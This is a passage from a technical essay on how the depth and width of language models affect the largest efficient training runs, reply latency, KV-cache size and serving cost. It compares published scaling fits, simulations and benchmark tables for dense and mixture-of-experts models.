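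Each GPU needs a minimum amount of work at a time, or it spends most of its time waiting for data. Call this minimum a square of weights with side d′, applied to b′ tokens. Keeping L blocks busy at once also takes about 2·L small batches in progress. The number of GPUs that the run can use is then

L × E × (d·d_ff / d′²) × (b / (2·L·E·b′)) = b·d·d_ff / (2·b′·d′²)

Depth cancels out. More blocks can occupy more GPUs, but filling them means cutting the batch into more pieces. A deeper model therefore needs more computation without being able to use more GPUs. Combining this with the compute needed at 20 tokens per parameter gives

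largest efficient run ∝ (b / L)² / E

Doubling the depth alone cuts the largest run to a quarter, and doubling the batch size quadruples it. The division by E comes from the rule of 20 tokens per *total* parameter, and it disappears if the rule counts active parameters instead. Even under the original rule, the division by E cancels out because the recipe allows batch size to grow as √E.

The baseline hardware is the H100, a GPU from 2022, in nodes of eight joined by a slower network. With a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 blocks, the full version of the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. A detailed simulation gives the same figure for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ for sparse ones. In the simulation, the limit is the point where utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. Larger runs are possible at lower utilization, up to about 2 × 10³¹ operations, where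 unavoidable delays would fill the whole three months.

### How much of the limit rests on assumptions

A dense model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ operations would have 13 trillion parameters. The recipe gives it about 590 blocks and a batch of 27 million tokens, so b/L is close to the 40,000 in the simple calculation. At this size, the logarithmic rule of Levine and colleagues would instead give 116 layers, the regression on the Chinchilla models would give 305, and a constant width-to-depth ratio of 64 would give 640. The limit falls with the square of depth, so it would be about 30 times higher with 116 layers than with 640.

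The assumed growth of batch size matters even more. Beyond a critical batch size, averaging over more tokens barely improves each update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute, because it takes more examples to find a better model's remaining errors. DeepSeek researchers had reported faster growth, with an exponent of 0.33, although many of their models had trained past the compute-optimal point. The table compares the effect of this faster growth with that of better hardware.

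| Change to the H100 baseline | Largest efficient dense run |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Any number of GPUs joined at the speed of links within a node | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both hardware changes | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size growing as C^0.33 | 3 × 10³³ |

A modest change in the exponent has such a large effect because a bigger run allows a bigger batch, which allows a still bigger run. If b/L grows as C^α, the limit as a multiple of the reference run (3 × 10²³ operations) is raised to the power 1/(1 − 2·α). With α at 0.2, a multiple of 67,000 becomes 110 million, a rise of about three orders of magnitude. The simulation gives a rise of five orders of magnitude.

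Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the higher figure "rather optimistic". A dense run of that size would also need about 10¹⁷ training tokens, thousands of times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. They estimate that even 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. If batch size grows fast, money and data would run out before the network limited training.

Hardware has moved part of the way down the table since 2024. Nvidia's newer racks use fast links to join 72 GPUs instead of eight. Each GB200 GPU has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 and twice the bandwidth to its neighbours, according to *LatentMoE* (2026). But arithmetic has become faster too, and a faster chip needs larger pieces of work to be fully used. In the bandwidth version of the formula, d′ is proportional to arithmetic speed divided by network bandwidth, and the limit falls with the fourth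 power of d′. This helps explain why the simulated limit for dense models is lower for the H100 than for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸. The imbalance is still growing. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) notes that Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation raises 8-bit arithmetic speed 3.5-fold over the GB300, but bandwidth within a rack only 1.67-fold.

In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach the limit in about three years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 1% of the compute at that limit. A developer with 10²⁴ operations can ignore the limit when choosing a shape, but deep models may still train slowly on ordinary software, as they did in the Gemstones runs.

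### Fewer layers, faster replies

Depth affects serving at every scale. In *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) found that models of the same size could differ 3.5-fold in latency, the time taken to complete a reply. With width fixed, latency rose in proportion to the number of layers. Changing the width of small models hardly affected latency. Among published models, MiniCPM-1B was slower than the much larger Qwen2.5-14B.

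They trained 63 models and added the ratio of width to depth, R, to the Chinchilla formula:

loss = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β)·(1 + ε·R^γ)

To simplify the fit, they gave α, β and γ the same value. The fit set that value at 0.61 and ε at 0.0011. The formula predicted the losses of larger models to within 1.2%, while the version without a shape term was off by 2.7% to 4.1%. The formula can't identify the best ratio because ε and γ are both positive, so predicted loss keeps falling as the model gets deeper and narrower. It estimates only how much loss a wider shape adds.

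Bian and colleagues then trained three models of different shapes, each with about a billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens. They timed each model on one A100 as it processed a single request with 128 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

| Model | Layers | Width | Width / depth | Average accuracy | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morph-1B-v1 | 24 | 2,048 | 85 | 0.52 | 3.61 s |
| Morph-1B-v2 | 16 | 2,560 | 160 | 0.52 | 2.57 s |
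| Morph-1B | 12 | 3,072 | 256 | 0.52 | 1.96 s |

Halving the depth made the model 1.8 times faster with no visible loss of accuracy. The formula predicts that the 12-layer shape raises loss by 1.6%, but Morph-1B also has about 10% more parameters in its layers, which would offset part of that. The timings reflect software as well as hardware. An A100 can read Morph-1B's weights in about 2 milliseconds, but each token took 7.7 milliseconds. Time per token also rose in proportion to depth in vLLM, a faster serving program, so the pattern isn't specific to the software behind these timings.

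### The fastest possible reply

Large models run on many GPUs at once, which changes the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts from a simple formula for the time a dense model needs to produce one token at short context:

time per token = 4·L·t·2·(√G − 1) + p·N / (G·B)

G is the number of GPUs, t is the time a message takes to pass between two of them (about a microsecond), p is the number of bytes per weight and B is the memory bandwidth of one GPU. Each layer has four matrix multiplications that must run in sequence: one for the queries, keys and values, one after attention, and two in the feed-forward part. After each multiplication, groups of about √G GPUs combine their results. The first term is the time spent on these exchanges, and the second is the time spent reading the weights.

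Adding GPUs shortens the reading but lengthens the exchanges, so there is a number of GPUs beyond which replies get slower. For large models, the shortest possible time is roughly

3·(4·L·t)^(2/3)·(p·N / B)^(1/3)

The minimum reply time grows as L·d^(2/3), where L is depth and d is width. With the parameter count fixed, it grows as L^(2/3), so halving the depth reduces it by a factor of about 1.6.

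If depth grows as about the fourth root of the parameter count, as in the Chinchilla models, the formula predicts that time per token grows as the square root of the parameter count. Google's best times for its PaLM models fit this closely, at 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Erdil warns against giving the match much weight, because the formula leaves out several effects that happen to roughly cancel.

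### When the lowest-loss shape is slower

Bian and colleagues followed the Morph work with the study of feed-forward and attention parameters described earlier. Writing r for the ratio between the two and x for d/√N, they fitted

loss = (a₀ + a₁·ln x + a₂/x)·(b₀ + b₁·ln r + b₂/r)·L_opt

L_opt is the lowest loss for the same parameter count and data. Setting the slopes to zero gives the best values, x = a₂/a₁ and r = b₂/b₁. With the coefficients fitted to models of 80 to 297 million parameters, x = 0.0078/0.0974 = 0.08 and r = 0.0065/0.0063 = 1.03. The formula has no depth term, so it applies only near the sizes and depths in the experiments. At 91 billion parameters it would give a width of 24,000, more than twice what the depth rules give.

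The team looked for two kinds of model. The Panda models, whose losses appeared earlier as the recommended shapes, have the lowest predicted loss. The Surefire models are the fastest that roughly match the loss of Meta's LLaMA-3.2 shapes. *Making LLMs faster without sacrificing accuracy*, the team's own summary of the work, gives their throughput, the number of tokens generated per second across all requests, on an H200 GPU with 128 requests at a time:

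| Model | Width | r | Query heads per key-value head | Loss | Throughput, relative to LLaMA-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B shape | 2,048 | 4.8 | 4 | 2.803 | – |
| Panda-1B | 2,560 | 1.07 | 4 | 2.782 | −33% |
| Surefire-1B | 2,560 | 3.6 | 9 | 2.804 | +21% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B shape | 3,072 | 3.0 | 3 | 2.625 | – |
| Panda-3B | 4,096 | 1.0 | 3 | 2.619 | −23% |
| Surefire-3B | 4,096 | 1.0 | 7 | 2.620 | +12% |

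With other serving software on the same GPU, Surefire-1B's advantage reached 47%, and on an A100 the gains reached 42%.

Panda-1B lowers loss by 0.7% but generates a third fewer tokens per second. It has more attention heads, so its key-value cache is larger, and the GPU must read that cache for every new token. Panda-3B and Surefire-3B have the same width, depth and feed-forward ratio, and differ only in how many query heads share each key and value head. That change raised throughput by 45% and loss by 0.001. Much of the gain therefore comes from grouping the heads rather than from the two quantities in the formula.

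### What experts cost to serve

A sparse model's arithmetic depends on its active parameters, but its memory reads soon depend on the total. If each token uses one in s of the experts, Erdil estimates the share of experts that a batch of b tokens needs as

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

DeepSeek-V3 routes each token to 8 of 256 experts, so s is 32. One token uses 3% of the experts, a batch of 32 uses 64% and a batch of 100 uses 96%, but each of those experts processes only a few tokens. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one 8-bit weight, so each weight must be used for about 300 tokens per read to keep the chip fully busy. With one expert in 32 active per token, that takes a batch of nearly 10,000 tokens.

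Sending data between GPUs also takes time. *LatentMoE* gives the example of Qwen3-235B running on 64 GB200 GPUs, with each token sent to 8 experts. At the chip's peak speed, the arithmetic for one token in one layer takes about 30 nanoseconds. Sending eight copies of the token's vector, at one byte per number, takes 36 nanoseconds, and the results still have to be sent back. Splitting every expert in two and using 16 of them would leave the arithmetic unchanged but nearly double the traffic. This is one reason why simulations of real clusters favour wider experts than loss does.

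*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on one of its own models, finds that the main bottleneck is often reading expert weights when replies must be fast, and routing between GPUs when throughput matters most. The model uses the LatentMoE design, which compresses each token's vector before sending it to the experts. The savings let Nvidia add experts and activate more of them per token. In such a model, the width of the compressed vector is another dimension to choose.

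Each added layer repeats these delays. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) reports timings for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on eight GPUs of a GB200 rack, each holding one token. One MoE layer took between 35 and 78 microseconds, depending on the software. At the fastest speed, 61 layers would take 2.2 milliseconds per token, excluding attention.

### One parameter count, different shapes

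The table compares three shapes of the dense model with about 91 billion parameters. The speeds come from Erdil's simple formula, assuming H100s and two bytes per weight. The costs assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| | Deep | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 112 | 72 | 50 |
| Width | 8,192 | 10,240 | 12,288 |
| Width / depth | 73 | 142 | 246 |
| Sequential matrix multiplications per token | 448 | 288 | 200 |
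| Highest speed for one user, tokens per second | 173 | 227 | 286 |
| Cache per token of context, ordinary attention | 3.7 MB | 2.9 MB | 2.5 MB |
| Cache per token of context, 8 key-value groups | 0.46 MB | 0.29 MB | 0.20 MB |
| Cost of reading the grouped cache, per million output tokens at a context of 100,000 | $7.7 | $5.0 | $3.4 |

The wide model can generate tokens 1.65 times as fast as the deep one. That probably understates the difference, because the simple formula ignores the time needed to start each operation. Erdil's fuller latency model adds about 11 microseconds per sequential step, which adds 4.8 milliseconds per token for the deep model and 2.2 for the wide one.

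With ordinary attention, the cache is proportional to L·d, so at a fixed parameter count it grows only as the square root of depth. With a fixed number of key-value groups, it grows in proportion to depth, and the deep model needs more than twice as much cache as the wide one. Grouping also reduces all three shapes to about 77 billion parameters. Serving more users at once doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per token, because each user has a separate cache. The variable-width models of Wu and colleagues reduce cache memory and traffic by about 15%, but they keep all their layers, so they don't shorten the sequence of steps.

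### When to accept a higher loss

Differences within the near-optimal band are too small to measure reliably, so the choice there should depend on hardware. Outside it, a developer has to weigh the serving gain against the extra training needed to recover the lost quality. By Liu and Gore's fit, loss is about 0.005 higher for the middle shape than for the deep one, and 0.017 higher for the wide shape. More training data could make up the difference without raising serving costs. By the same fit, the middle shape would need 27% more tokens and the wide one 2.3 times as many. If the true curve is four times flatter, as the controlled experiments suggested, they would need only 6% and 20% more tokens.

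For a model with heavy use at long contexts, the middle shape looks like a good trade-off. It cuts the grouped cache by 36% and raises the top speed by 31%. Training takes three times as much compute per token as generating text, so if a model is trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, serving it takes as much compute as training did once it has handled 5.4 trillion. Serving matches training sooner in GPU time, because generating text uses the hardware inefficiently. The wide shape is harder to justify unless the speed of a single reply matters more than almost anything else.

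Before changing the depth, it makes sense to try measures that raise loss less, such as grouping the key-value heads. Another is speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together. This leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, and in Erdil's model it raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost per token. Running attention and the feed-forward part in parallel, as Google's PaLM does, can halve the number of sequential steps. By the simple formula, this would raise the deep model's top speed to 267 tokens per second, close to that of the wide one, but it changes the architecture, so its effect on loss needs a separate test.

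A model with fewer layers can still need more sequential steps. The 8-billion-parameter hourglass model of Liao and colleagues has 22 layers, compared with 32 in the conventional version. But each hourglass layer has four feed-forward blocks in a row, so the model performs about 220 sequential matrix multiplications instead of 128. Having fewer attention layers helps at long contexts, where reading the cache takes most of the time, but at short contexts the extra steps could make replies slower.

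The best depth also depends on how long users will wait. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports that among small models, deeper ones were generally more accurate for their parameter count, but not always for their latency. With a latency limit of three seconds, 12 layers did best among the depths tested, and with longer limits, deeper models did better. A developer who processes documents overnight in large batches, with short contexts, has little reason to accept a higher loss for a shallower model.
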